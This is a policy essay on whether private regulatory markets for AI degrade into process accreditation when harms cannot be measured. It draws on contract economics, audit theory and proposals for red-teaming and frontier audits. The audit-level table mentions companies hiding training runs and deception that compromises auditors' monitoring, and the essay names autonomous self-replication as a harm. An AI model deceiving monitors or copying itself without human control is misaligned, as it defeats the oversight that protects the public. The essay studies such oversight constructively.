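# Whether regulatory markets for AI collapse into process accreditation when outcomes cannot be measured

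## How regulatory markets for AI are meant to work

In a regulatory market, companies must buy oversight from competing private regulators, which the government licenses and supervises. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield proposed the general idea in 2017, then adapted it to AI with Jack Clark, who was at OpenAI at the time and later co-founded Anthropic. They argue that governments know too little about AI to write detailed rules for it, while the companies that do know enough should not decide how much risk everyone else bears. The government therefore decides which results it wants, and the private regulators compete to find ways of achieving them.

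### One licence, from application to revocation

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), the fullest version of the proposal, describes three parties. The government sets outcome targets, which are results that a private regulator must achieve across the companies it oversees. Private regulators, which may be businesses or nonprofits, work out what a company has to do to reach those results and check that it does. The companies that build AI or put it into their products are the regulators' clients. A client can choose its regulator and switch to another, but it must have one. The regulator's power over a client comes partly from their contract and partly from the government, which authorises the regulator to collect fines and impose requirements. A client in good standing with a licensed regulator is also in good standing with the government (Hadfield, *Legal Infrastructure for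 Transformative AI Governance*, 2026).

To regulate self-driving cars, for example, the government first sets a target. This could be a number, such as a ceiling on accidents or traffic congestion (Hadfield suggests an accident rate below that of human drivers), or a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. A firm that wants to regulate self-driving car companies applies for a licence, and the government evaluates whether the firm's system looks capable of meeting the target. Once licensed, the firm signs up clients. It might require them to share their vehicles' data and use machine learning to find driving behaviour that raises the risk of an accident. If it finds any, it might make the client carry out a risk assessment, or go further and use its own tools to modify the client's algorithms or data sources. The government does not prescribe any of these methods.

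The government tracks accident rates on the roads and works out how much a particular regulator has contributed to any excess. Suppose the ceiling is 2 accidents per million miles, and one regulator has three clients, which drove 10, 6 and 4 million miles in a year and had 15, 12 and 21 accidents. Together they had 48 accidents in 20 million miles, or 2.4 per million, which is over the ceiling. The first two clients are within the limit, but the third had 5.25 accidents per million miles. The government must judge whether the regulator was too lenient with the third client or whether that client drives in harder conditions than the others. This takes some statistical work, but the data exist because people notice crashes and count them.

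If the government finds that a regulator is performing badly, it can attach conditions to the regulator's licence, suspend it or revoke it. After a revocation, the regulator's clients have to sign with another regulator. This is one reason the scheme needs several regulators in each field, because a government that had licensed only one would find it hard to shut it down.

In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, the government could use spot tests as well as accident statistics. A spot test is a check that the government itself makes on a sample of a regulator's clients to see whether the regulator's verdicts hold. In banking, the government could pull random samples of transactions from a regulator's clients and look for money laundering. With drones, it could try to break into the algorithms that a regulator has passed as secure.

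Clients choose among private regulators by comparing cost and efficiency. Hadfield and Clark write that these regulators do not compete "on the quality of their regulatory services", meaning how far they achieve the public's goals. The licence already sets the level each regulator must achieve. In *More Markets, More Justice*, Hadfield (2019) gives the example of a city that licenses private regulators of rental housing. A regulator there can charge lower fees only by finding a cheaper way to meet the city's goals, because it loses its licence if it misses them. This assumes that the city finds out when a regulator misses the goals. Hadfield writes that the integrity of the model rests entirely on the government's capacity to regulate the regulators.

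### From a book about law to a proposal about AI

The model first appeared in "Markets for rules", a chapter of Hadfield's 2017 book *Rules for a flat world*, which was about the law of a global, digital economy in general. The book called the government's new role, regulating the private suppliers of rules, "superregulation". *Superregulation* (Hadfield, 2017), presented at a conference in June of that year, described the scheme as an extension of something regulators already did. Governments sometimes set a target, such as an accident rate or a limit on the release of toxins, and let each company find its own way to meet it. Under superregulation, approved private regulators would compete to find ways to meet the target.

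Hadfield's 2019 essay uses pollution as an example. Each private regulator would have to show that pollution stays under the government's threshold across all the factories it oversees. One regulator might prescribe equipment and another procedures, and they might charge different prices. Hadfield considered the nearest existing case to be legal services in the United Kingdom, where a 2007 act created a Legal Services Board whose only function is to approve the bodies that regulate lawyers. Hadfield conceded that the system was not yet very competitive, because those bodies had grown out of the old trade associations and switching between them was costly.

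The AI version followed in December 2019 as a preprint, Clark and Hadfield's *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). It already contained the self-driving example and, in almost the same words, the premise that regulators do not compete on quality. A second preprint, Hadfield and Clark's *Regulatory Markets* (2023), broadened the subject from AI safety to AI governance. The 2026 article, in the law journal *Jurimetrics*, keeps the core of the model and adds, among other things, a sketch of how a government might license firms to test advanced models for biological-weapons risk.

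A smaller change between the last two versions, in the passage on revoking licences, bears directly on the dispute. The 2023 version called for governments to keep the market competitive. The 2026 version first calls for them to develop the technical expertise to evaluate the outcomes that private regulators achieve, and for them to make the threat of losing a licence realistic.

### The two deficits

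Hadfield and Clark propose regulatory markets to fix two faults in existing AI regulation. They call the first a technical deficit, meaning that the rules are not detailed enough for a developer to know what to build. They contrast this with toy safety rules. In Canada, a soft toy fails if its fabric, held at 45 degrees, catches fire within one second of touching a flame and the flame then travels 127 millimetres in seven seconds or less. There is no comparable test for whether an AI system is "fair", "robust" or "explainable". Fairness alone has many statistical definitions, and no system can satisfy all of them at once.

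Governments have mostly hoped that private standards bodies would supply the missing detail. Hadfield and Clark call this a false hope, and their main example is ISO/IEC 42001, an AI management standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It requires a business to adopt an AI policy and objectives, assess impacts against those objectives, keep documents and logs, and employ competent people, but it lets the business decide the technical substance.

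The second fault is a democratic deficit, in which private bodies make choices that belong to the public. Nobody objected when engineers wrote the standards for steam boilers in the nineteenth century, because everyone agreed that riverboat boilers should not explode. But people disagree about how much unequal treatment a hiring algorithm may produce, and engineering cannot resolve that disagreement. Most of the experts on ISO's technical committees work for companies that will adopt the standards, and the public must pay to read them. Hadfield and Clark spent about $2,500 on the fourteen AI standards that ISO had produced by the summer of 2022.

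A regulatory market is supposed to repair the technical deficit through competition and the democratic deficit through outcome targets that elected governments set. These targets hold private regulators accountable and make it legitimate for private firms to regulate at all. A scheme that lost its targets would have trouble with both accountability and legitimacy.

### What competition is supposed to add

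Hadfield and Clark mainly want regulatory markets to attract investment in new regulatory technology. They expect that overseeing AI will take other AI systems, along with monitoring tools and test methods that do not exist yet, and they doubt that the public sector will build them. As a rough measure of the imbalance in resources, the 2019 preprint compared the US National Science Foundation's total spending in 2017, about $6 billion, with the $16.5 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent on research and development alone. If companies had to buy oversight, investors would have a reason to fund it. A safety team inside an AI company could also leave, turn its research into regulatory tools, prove to a government that they work, and sell them across the industry. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper that models regulatory markets mathematically, leaves open whether people would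 do this.

The second claimed benefit is lower cost through specialisation. A supplier that makes only brakes and sells them to many car manufacturers can often make them better and more cheaply than the manufacturers could themselves. Hadfield expects the same of firms that specialise in turning broad public goals into workable procedures.

Hadfield and Clark illustrate the remaining two benefits, choice among methods and service across borders, with one example. They imagine seven private regulators of facial recognition, all responsible for ensuring that the technology works similarly for different demographic groups. Three audit the training data, three run statistical tests on the system in operation, and the seventh convenes jury-like panels to judge test cases. Country A trusts all seven and licenses them. Country B does not trust the juries, and Country C does not trust checks on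 training data. A company that signs with one of the statistical testers can then sell in all three countries, while a company that prefers the data auditors cannot sell in Country C. Each country keeps its own targets, so a company may still have to meet different numbers in different places, but it deals with one regulator and one method, and the countries do not need a treaty.

Hadfield and Clark add that the government's own task should get easier. It would supervise perhaps five or ten regulators instead of, say, a thousand companies, and the regulators would have a motive to expose rivals that cheat. Hadfield and Clark also admit that the market could fail for lack of customers. If only two or three companies build a given kind of AI, they probably could not support several regulators, and few companies build the most advanced models.

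### Outcomes, processes and accreditation

The dispute over regulatory markets is about what a licence depends on, and regulatory theory has names for the options. Outcome-based regulation specifies a result and lets the company choose the method. Process-based regulation, which Clark and Hadfield also call management-based, requires a company to evaluate the risks its business creates, draw up a plan for managing them and follow it. The company is penalised for having no plan or for breaking it. Principles-based regulation states a goal in general terms, such as a "reasonably low" incidence of accidents, without giving a figure.

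Hadfield and Clark treat principles as a kind of outcome, which is often fair. Officials can assess "reasonably low" if they have the accident reports. But when a principle concerns an event that nobody can observe, officials have no such reports and may have little to examine except the regulator's methods.

Ordinary accreditation examines methods. For example, a factory that wants to show customers it takes quality seriously hires a certification firm to audit it against ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. A national accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, checks whether the certification firm's auditors are competent, whether the firm is independent of the businesses it audits, and whether it follows proper audit procedures. The accreditation body does not set a maximum share of faulty goods for certified factories and withdraw accreditation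 from certifiers whose factories exceed it. Process accreditation is recognition of this kind, based on staff, independence, methods and documents regardless of results.

In both regulatory markets and accreditation, a public or officially recognised body oversees private firms that compete for paying clients. According to Hadfield, the difference is that a private regulator's licence to operate in a regulatory market depends on achieving designated outcomes. Governments oversee some existing private regulators, but without that condition. Legislation may already lean towards accreditation, since California's SB 813, passed in September 2026, designates "independent verification organizations" for AI on the basis of "expertise, independence, and documented methods", according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury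 and colleagues, 2026).

Supporters know that most of the targets for AI are still missing. In April 2024 the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which Hadfield had directed, brought together 33 experts to plan how regulatory markets might work in practice. The institute's *Can a market-based regulatory framework help govern AI?* listed clear goals for safe AI among the things governments still needed.

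The collapse claim is that when nobody can measure the outcome, a government can license private regulators only on their staff, independence, methods and documents. The regulatory market would then become process accreditation and lose the benefits its proponents expect from competition. Defenders respond by proposing a mixed regime, in which the government audits processes, adds proxy metrics (measurable stand-ins for the outcome, such as safety test scores) and runs its own spot tests.

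## The theoretical argument that licensing becomes accreditation

A government that cannot measure a result might still find some other way to hold private regulators to it, so the collapse claim needs an argument. It has four steps:

1. The licence fixes the quality of oversight in a regulatory market, because clients choose their regulator on cost and convenience.
2. When nobody can measure the outcome, the government has to base the licence on staff, methods and documents.
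3. A licence with that basis does not fix quality, so regulators start to compete on price and leniency.
4. The government has to approve each regulator's methods in advance, so regulators settle on methods it already accepts, and the variety that competition was meant to produce disappears.

No critic seems to have published the whole argument, so the version here is a reconstruction. The first step comes from Hadfield and Clark's own description of their scheme. The rest comes from organisation theory and the economics of contracts, mostly from older works that are not about AI.

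The closest critique in the AI debate is AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, which objects that developers would choose and pay the organisations that certify them. This objection is strongest when officials cannot see outcomes. If they could see that a regulator's clients were causing too many accidents, they could revoke its licence, so the regulator would have a good reason to be strict with the companies that pay it.

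### Step 1: the licence fixes quality

Supporters of regulatory markets rely on this premise when asked why private regulators would not compete by being more lenient. VentureBeat's *An AI regulation strategy that could really work* gives this answer, and on The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Private Governance*, Hadfield called government oversight the "backstop against a race to the bottom".

Customers could also keep quality high. Hadfield pointed out that businesses will not use a chatbot for customer service unless someone can assure them that it won't make things up. But these businesses are mostly protecting themselves from the money they would lose if the chatbot misinformed their customers. They lose nothing in particular if the same model helps a stranger make a toxin, so preventing harm to third parties depends almost entirely on the licence.

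The proponents' account is inconsistent about whether regulators compete on quality. In the 2026 article they do not, because the licence has already set the level. But on the podcast, Hadfield described regulators competing to show the government that they can reduce bioweapons risk further than their rivals, which would push the required standard up over time. Andrew Freedman, who co-founded Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes this kind of scheme, similarly described certifiers trying to prove that the cars they certify crash less often than the cars other firms certify.

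This scheme is probably better than the one in the article, since it would give regulators a reason to exceed the minimum. But it also needs better measurement, because officials would have to rank regulators against each other instead of only checking whether each one meets the minimum. Competition on quality therefore can't make up for missing data about results.

### Step 2: the licence comes to depend on staff, methods and documents

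Officials can sometimes wait and see how a regulator's clients behave. Whether this works depends on how often the harm happens.

Suppose a private regulator oversees five developers of advanced AI for ten years, or 50 developer-years. Each developer has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe in any year if the regulator is lax, and a 0.1% chance if it is good. The probability of no catastrophe in the ten years is then about 0.61 (0.99^50) under the lax regulator and 0.95 (0.999^50) under the good one. An official who initially thought the regulator equally likely to be lax or good should, after ten years without a catastrophe, be only about 61% confident that it was good.

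A lax regulator with five clients would have to operate for about sixty years (299 developer-years) before its chance of a clean record fell below 5%. Revoking a licence after the first catastrophe would remove only 39% of lax regulators within the decade, each after the harm had occurred. These figures also overstate how well a track record identifies lax regulators, because they assume that the risks are constant and independent. In practice the clients' models would change every few months, so the early years of the record would cover systems no longer in use.

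Driverless cars are at the other extreme, because their accidents are frequent enough to measure. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, mentioned graphs from Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re that compare accidents and injuries in Waymo's cars with those under human drivers. Suppose a fleet drives 270 million miles under a limit of 2 accidents per million miles. A fleet exactly at that limit would have about 540 accidents, and chance would typically change the total by about 23. A fleet that was 10% worse would have about 594, a total that a fleet at the limit would be unlikely to reach by chance.

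Even on the roads, this works only for common harms. In the United States, a little over one person dies per 100 million miles driven, so 270 million miles would bring only about three deaths. A regulator could be meaningfully better or worse than its rivals at preventing deaths, and officials might not know for years. Whether officials can license on results depends more on the particular harm than on the industry.

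Officials have to look at something else when the record contains too little information. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, observed that a manager can check only how people behave and what results they get. Which of these is useful depends on whether the manager can measure results and whether anyone understands the process that produces them.

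| | Process well understood | Process poorly understood |
|---|---|---|
| **Results measurable** | Check behaviour or results (Apollo moon programme) | Check results (fashion boutique) |
| **Results hard to measure** | Check behaviour (tin-can factory) | Select people carefully and rely on shared values and ritual (research laboratory) |

A supervisor in a tin-can factory who sees every worker and machine performing the right steps knows the cans are good without inspecting them. Nobody could write rules that would make someone a successful buyer for a fashion boutique, but the shop can look at each buyer's sales and markdowns. Neither approach works in a research laboratory, because no set of rules leads reliably to a discovery and it may take decades to learn how much a discovery was worth.

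NASA could measure the outcome of an Apollo mission perfectly, since the capsule either came back or it didn't. It still had hundreds of ground controllers monitoring every step, because a single failure would have done too much harm. A government worried about AI catastrophes would therefore have a reason to control the process even if it could also measure the outcome. The comparison with AI is limited, however, because NASA knew which steps to monitor.

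Process accreditation treats AI oversight like the tin-can factory, on the assumption that models will be safe if their regulator follows the right procedures. Nobody can yet specify procedures that would guarantee this for the most serious risks, so oversight of those risks is in the same position as the research laboratory. Ouchi argued that organisations in this position use what he called clan control. They hire people with long professional training, and keep up seminars, publications and other ceremonies that remind everyone what they are trying to achieve, "even if they can't tell whether or not they are achieving it".

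Under clan control, people can tolerate great uncertainty about performance only if their goals hardly differ. A private regulator earns fees from companies it may need to obstruct, so its goals can differ a good deal from the government's. A nonprofit full of committed safety researchers might come closer to meeting this condition than a firm that answers to investors. If Ouchi is right, the collapse claim may be too optimistic, because it assumes that accreditation would at least ensure good procedures, and nobody knows which procedures are good.

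The political scientist James Q. Wilson offered an explanation in *Bureaucracy* (1989) for why officials would check procedures. He classified public agencies by whether managers can see what their staff do and whether they can see the results. He called an agency where managers can see the work but not the results a procedural organisation, and argued that its managers fall back on standard procedures because procedures are what they can observe. In a peacetime army, for example, commanders can inspect training and equipment in detail, but only a war would show whether any of it works. An agency that licenses AI regulators would be in much the same situation. Its officials could watch the regulators' staff at work and read their reports, but could not see whether a catastrophe had become less likely.

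In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) recommended process-based regulation over rules that prescribe a technology or set an outcome when officials cannot easily measure results and companies differ too much for one technology to suit them all. AI fits that description fairly well. Drawing on food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection, they concluded that the approach can be effective, but that it requires officials to intervene at several stages of production and leaves much ambiguity about what counts as good management.

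Proposals for overseeing AI testers already point in this direction. *AI Gatekeepers* (2026) recommends accreditation and independence requirements for the firms that check AI systems. These would be modelled on the European Union's notified bodies, which are organisations that member states designate to assess certain products before sale. The firms would also disclose their testing methods in aggregate and issue short certificates or scores for individual systems. Independence and disclosure are useful, but a firm could provide both and still miss a dangerous capability.

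Documents are also weak evidence because the companies control much of what goes into them. Paris, Moon and Guo (2026), in *Don't Trust the Process*, point out that developers in a race may be tempted to misrepresent their systems' performance, and that outsiders often can't access the components and information needed to check.

Officials cannot observe a catastrophe until it happens, but they can examine more than paperwork. They can attack a model to see whether its safeguards break, or use a proxy metric. The fact that nobody can count the outcome therefore does not by itself mean that the licence must depend on methods. Hadfield and Clark's main answer relies on this point.

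### Hadfield and Clark's answer: expert judgement of an outcome

Hadfield and Clark explain how a government could license firms that do red teaming, which means deliberately attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses. In their example, the aim is to reduce the risk that someone uses an advanced model to create a biological weapon.

The government announces when it expects to license red-teaming firms and sets a date by which every developer of advanced models must have a paid contract with one of them. It then appoints a group of experts to run the licensing. The experts judge each firm against a general principle, so they do not need a numerical measure. The principle is roughly that the firm's work should justify "high confidence" that state-of-the-art attacks on a model would not make non-state actors any better at producing certain dangerous toxins. The experts decide what counts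 as high confidence, as a state-of-the-art attack, and as a model that is not vulnerable.

The group can give early guidance to firms that plan to apply. It makes its first decisions based on what applicants submit, then evaluates the licensed firms' systems, technology and performance, perhaps quite often at first. Over time the experts add more detailed requirements or specific metrics. Hadfield and Clark insist that the group focuses on outcomes throughout, because it always asks whether advanced models significantly increase the threat from bioterrorism.

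Hadfield made the same point on The Cognitive Revolution, saying that an outcome threshold could be qualitative and judged by experts. She compared this to negligence law, which expects companies to take reasonable precautions against harming people. It seems to me that the comparison would support the opposite conclusion if negligence were a licensing system.

A court in a negligence case judges how the company behaved. A company that took reasonable precautions usually isn't liable, even if someone was hurt. Harm matters because it brings the case to court, so a careless company that happens to hurt no one pays nothing. With bioweapons, the aim is to prevent the harm that would lead to a case.

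Two red-teaming firms could have equally qualified staff, the same methods and equally good paperwork, yet only one might have passed models that a determined attacker could use to make a toxin. Outcome licensing would treat these firms differently, while accreditation would treat them alike. Experts could not tell the firms apart by reading their submissions alone, but they would learn something about results if they hired their own attackers and broke a model that one of the firms had passed.

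Hadfield and Clark's scheme allows for both accreditation and licensing based on outcomes. The first licences have to be based on what firms submit, because new firms have no performance to evaluate, so the scheme starts out as a form of accreditation. It is more demanding than the ordinary kind, since the experts ask whether a method works, whereas an ISO 9001 auditor mostly asks whether a factory follows its own documented method. The scheme could move towards outcome licensing later if the experts collected evidence that the firms did not supply. Even then, it would be harder to show that a model is secure than to show that it is vulnerable, which takes only one successful attack, since a hundred attacks may fail only because the attackers weren't good enough.

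*What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*, a shorter and more recent statement of the model by Hadfield and Freedman, leans further towards accreditation. The government defines the outcomes, and independent verification organizations compete for licences by showing "through their plans" that their methods are independent, credible and adequate to the risks. The government can revoke a licence if the plan proves misleading, if the verifier loses its independence, or if new technology makes its methods obsolete. Failure to achieve the outcomes is not among the listed grounds, though the list may not be meant as complete, since this is a brief essay for general readers. Still, none of the listed grounds would let the government revoke the licence of a verifier that was honest, independent and up to date but whose clients kept causing harm. Hadfield and Freedman call what licensing produces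 "accredited oversight".

Hadfield would presumably reject the label. On the podcast, Hadfield complained that AI governance has defaulted to checking boxes and setting up untested oversight processes, and said that licensing must not amount to filling in the right forms and showing officials something plausible. An expert group that relied on submissions would fail that standard.

### Step 3: regulators compete on price and leniency

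Suppose a licence certifies methods but does not specify the result. *The Proper Scope of Government* (Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, 1997) analyses a similar problem, with private prisons as its main example. A contractor can put effort *e* into cutting costs, which saves *c(e)* but reduces quality by *b(e)* in ways the contract cannot rule out, such as by hiring less experienced guards. If each unit of effort costs one unit of money, the socially optimal effort is where *c′(e) − b′(e) = 1*. The contractor keeps the savings but does not bear the damage, so it continues until *c′(e) = 1* and cuts costs too much.

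An AI regulator might do the equivalent by skipping a round of test attacks on a client's model. Suppose this saves $1 million but adds $5 million in expected harm to the public. The regulator can then charge less than a rival that runs the tests, and if officials can't see the difference, the rival will have to skip them too or lose clients.

The same model contains the best argument for private provision. A contractor has a stronger reason than a salaried official to invent ways of improving quality, because it can bargain for a share of the gain. But Hart, Shleifer and Vishny assume that the government can recognise an improvement, even if it could not prove the improvement in court. The government may be unable to recognise an improvement that lowers the risk of a one-in-a-thousand catastrophe. The contractor would then still have an incentive to cut costs but would lose much of its incentive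 to improve quality.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) explains that when an employee divides limited attention among several tasks, rewarding the tasks the employer can measure draws effort away from the others. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking. A private regulator whose licence depends on complete records and qualified staff would likewise put more effort into meeting those requirements and less into unplanned, possibly fruitless searches for dangers that nobody has thought of.

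Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task can't be measured, the best contract may pay a fixed wage with no performance incentives. For AI oversight, that would suggest regulators whose income does not depend on winning clients, which is close to the opposite of a competitive market.

A similar problem could arise one level up, among the bodies that decide who counts as a qualified AI auditor. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* warns that programmes for training and certifying auditors may lower their quality to offer credentials more cheaply and quickly. On the podcast, Freedman wanted the government to examine whether a certifier could afford to refuse certification. If a firm would go bankrupt unless it certified four out of five AI labs, Freedman said, it would find a way to do so.

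On the same podcast, Labenz brought up the credit rating agencies, which gave high ratings to bad mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Hadfield replied that the agencies' case was different because the government had created the demand for ratings, protected the agencies from liability and then failed to oversee the quality of their work. The distinction is fair but doesn't help much with rare harms. Bonds default often enough for officials to compare ratings with results, so the government could have checked the agencies' work. A government overseeing tests of AI for bioweapons risk could be as diligent as Hadfield wants and still lack results to compare with the tests.

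This step is overstated in one respect, because accreditation can set a minimum for whatever it specifies. If every regulator must spend 200 hours attacking each model, with attackers who have certain qualifications, then price competition cannot remove the hours. It can only make them less useful, for example if the attackers repeat familiar tricks. How far quality falls depends on how much of the valuable work officials can specify in advance, and on what the clients want. A developer afraid of lawsuits or of losing business customers may pay extra for a strict regulator. Government checks could also change the regulators' incentives, a possibility that *Both eyes open* models.

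### Step 4: methods converge

Facial recognition is Hadfield and Clark's clearest example of a market in which regulators can keep using different methods. The seven regulators in the example use three methods, and all can get a licence because each can show, with its own method, that a system treats demographic groups similarly.

The example works because anyone with a large enough set of labelled photographs can count how often a system misidentifies people in each group, so one method can be used to check another. Hadfield and Clark suggest that a company overseen by the jury-style regulator could generate data to help a sceptical country decide whether the juries were achieving its demographic goals. Bioweapons risk has no equivalent count to resolve a conflict between the findings of an expert panel and those of an automated attack.

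Even so, the countries in the example decide partly on methods. Two of them turn some regulators away because they distrust the jury panels or the data audits. This gives companies that want to sell everywhere through a single regulator a reason to choose the statistical testers. Hadfield and Clark also expect pressure in the other direction, since a company that prefers the juries might lobby the sceptical country to accept them. But a new method would start with fewer customers and, without a shared measure of results, would struggle to persuade sceptical governments.

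*The Audit Society* (1997), by the accounting scholar Michael Power, gives a reason to expect the approved methods to resemble each other. Power described how auditors moved from examining an activity directly to examining the systems an organisation uses to control itself, and how organisations then reshaped their work so that auditors could examine it. In that environment, a method that produces tidy records would have an advantage over one that relies on a talented attacker's hunches, regardless of which found more dangers.

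The cost of entry could further reduce the number of private regulators. In *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*, Leicht considers having the government require private regulators to meet strict security standards, since they would hold sensitive information about their clients' models. Leicht prefers this to exempting some developers from the private system, but notes that an expensive standard would make it harder for new regulators to enter.

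Convergence is the weakest step in the argument, because it assumes that officials approve methods when they could approve people instead. Ouchi thought that organisations that judge people by their values and motivation can tolerate very different styles of work, and that this encourages experimentation when nobody understands what works. Universities hire researchers on this basis and do not approve each experiment. Ouchi also warned that a control system based on unreliable measurements would reward "a narrow range of maladaptive behavior". If he is right, a government that licensed trusted teams and let them choose their own methods might preserve more variety than one that insisted on a poor metric. But the government would be trusting teams that compete for business from the companies they examine.

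### Three versions of the claim

The theory does not support the strong version of the argument, that no benefit of competition survives once the licence certifies methods. An accredited regulator with twenty clients can still spread the cost of a testing tool that no single client would build, and a specialist can still become better at testing than a generalist. Regulators can also work across borders without outcome targets. Hadfield's own example of something close to a regulatory market is an arrangement for medical devices in which several countries accept a single audit from a shared list of certifiers. Those audits check compliance with quality-control standards.

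Investment in new technology, the benefit that Hadfield and Clark care about most, would continue because companies would still have to buy oversight. But the benefit would be weaker, because investors would back the tools that help a regulator keep its licence and please its clients, and those may not be the tools that reduce risk the most.

The moderate version of the argument is that regulatory markets keep their lower costs and specialised expertise but can no longer guarantee quality. This follows fairly directly from the economics of contracts if officials have no independent evidence about results. The loss is serious because Hadfield and Clark rely on outcome targets to justify giving private firms public authority. A government that licenses methods has approved how a firm works without establishing that the public gets the protection it voted for.

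The narrow version limits the claim to rare or diffuse harms. Rare harms leave officials with too few events, as in the 50 developer-years. Diffuse harms may happen every day, but they affect so many people and have so many causes that nobody can trace them to one regulator's clients, even with more years of data. Kaminski argues in *The Developing Law of AI* that risk regulation in general struggles with harms that are hard to quantify, and that it tends to focus on improving a technology when regulators should sometimes ask whether anyone ought to use it at all. A regulatory market with numerical targets could have the same bias, because officials would set targets for the harms they can count.

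*Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, Fathom's own summary of a February 2026 workshop, suggests that evaluations may leave much unmeasured. It reports panellists' view that evaluations mostly test for harms people already know about and know how to measure, and that typical tests use a handful of prompts although real failures can emerge after hundreds of exchanges. It also says that competition among verifiers "drives a race to the top on evaluations". Competition could produce better tests for those failures, but only if someone can recognise which tests are better.

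The theory best supports a combination of the moderate and narrow versions. Where harms are rare or diffuse and officials have no evidence of their own, the licence does not guarantee quality, though competition can still lower costs and build expertise. How much of AI regulation this covers depends on what governments want to prevent. Accidents, fraudulent transactions and unequal error rates in facial recognition are all countable. Hadfield and Freedman give five examples of areas where governments might define outcomes. Two of them, child safety and self-harm, involve incidents that officials could try to count, though linking them to a particular chatbot may be difficult. A third, disinformation, is diffuse. The other two, bio-risk and autonomous replication, in which an AI system copies itself without human control, are dangers that governments hope never to see even once.

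Freedman has accepted part of this argument, saying on The Cognitive Revolution that outcomes are easy to set where AI can be compared with a human, as in driving, and harder where nobody reports incidents or where the first incident would be catastrophic. Freedman said regulatory markets might not be the answer for such harms, and wanted to amend California's SB 813 to exclude the largest ones. In the same conversation, Hadfield repeatedly used bioweapons as an example of what the market could regulate.

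## The theoretical case for mixed regimes

Defenders of regulatory markets respond to the claim that these markets collapse into process accreditation by proposing that government officials check private regulators' work directly. Officials can run adversarial tests on a model that a regulator has approved, compare models on a common test, or pay a second team to repeat an audit. These checks don't measure the chance of a catastrophe, but they might give officials enough information to make a lax regulator fear losing its licence.

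A mixed regime adds these checks to process audits. It draws on Hadfield and Clark's original scheme, a plan by the nonprofit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) for auditing AI companies, and Fathom's campaign for independent verification.

### The checks in the original scheme

Hadfield and Clark's proposal already allows the government to sample transactions from a regulator's clients, attack systems that the regulator has passed as secure, and listen to rival regulators. These checks suit different harms. Sampling measures an outcome. Some of the transactions in a bank's records are money laundering whether or not anyone has noticed, and officials can estimate the share by sampling enough of them. They cannot measure the risk of a pandemic this way, because the pandemic would not appear in a sample of chatbot conversations. Attacks are more useful against rare harms,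 since officials may find the weakness before a criminal does.

A regulator knows what thorough testing costs, so it can tell when a competitor's fee is too low to pay for it. But it also gains from a false accusation, and Hadfield and Clark concede that regulators might collude instead of reporting each other. Officials would have to check each tip, so tips mainly help them decide where to test. A proposal on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) would give AI companies a similar role by making each one pay part of the damage from a competitor's catastrophe, so that each has a financial reason to monitor the others.

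### Audited processes

A process audit does not prevent the second step of the collapse argument, where officials fall back on checking staff, methods and documents, because it is itself a check of that kind. It does limit the damage in the third step, where regulators compete on price and leniency, because a regulator cannot skip work that officials specify and check.

Rules about evaluator independence show how process audits fail when used alone. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve evaluation organisations, has a standard for independent AI evaluations called AEF-1. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, the researcher Joe Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that the standard's employment check misses recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. If he is right, an evaluator could pass the check while hoping for a job at the company under evaluation.

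Better rules could close some of these gaps. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests making staff sell their shares in AI companies, keeping recent industry employees off regulators' boards and capping the share of staff with industry experience. Bak-Coleman also complains that an evaluator may go easy on a company to be invited back. This is harder to fix because the pressure comes from the client's freedom to choose its evaluator, which a regulatory market needs.

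Process audits are more valuable as a guide for testers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), AVERI's proposal, describes how an audit can be accurate about the system it examined but still wrong about the company. Auditors might correctly find that a company's main product is well controlled but miss an internal model with much broader permissions. Or the company might relax a filter the week after the audit. To know what to test, testers need a list of models, records of computing use and the settings of each deployed system, which only a process audit can supply.

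Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, and they define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve.

| Level | What auditors get | What they can catch | What they can miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AAL-1** | A few weeks or more with one system, plus some internal documents | Dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in documentation | Capabilities that take skill to bring out; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
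| **AAL-2** | Months with several systems, partial access to their internals, test logs and staff interviews | Sloppiness; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| **AAL-3** | Years of monitoring, with full access to every model and record | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
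| **AAL-4** | Several independent teams, verified hardware and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought auditors could already work at AAL-1, and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 might become possible during 2027 with heavy investment. They are very uncertain about the costs.

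The levels grade how sure auditors can be about what a company is doing, not how safe its models are. Brundage and colleagues list unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques among the uncertainties that remain even at AAL-3. An auditor could therefore be certain that a company followed a safety procedure, even though the procedure does not work. AAL-3 also requires someone other than the audited company to pay, so the more confidence a government wants, the further it has to move from a market in which clients buy their own oversight.

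### Proxy metrics and the crash test

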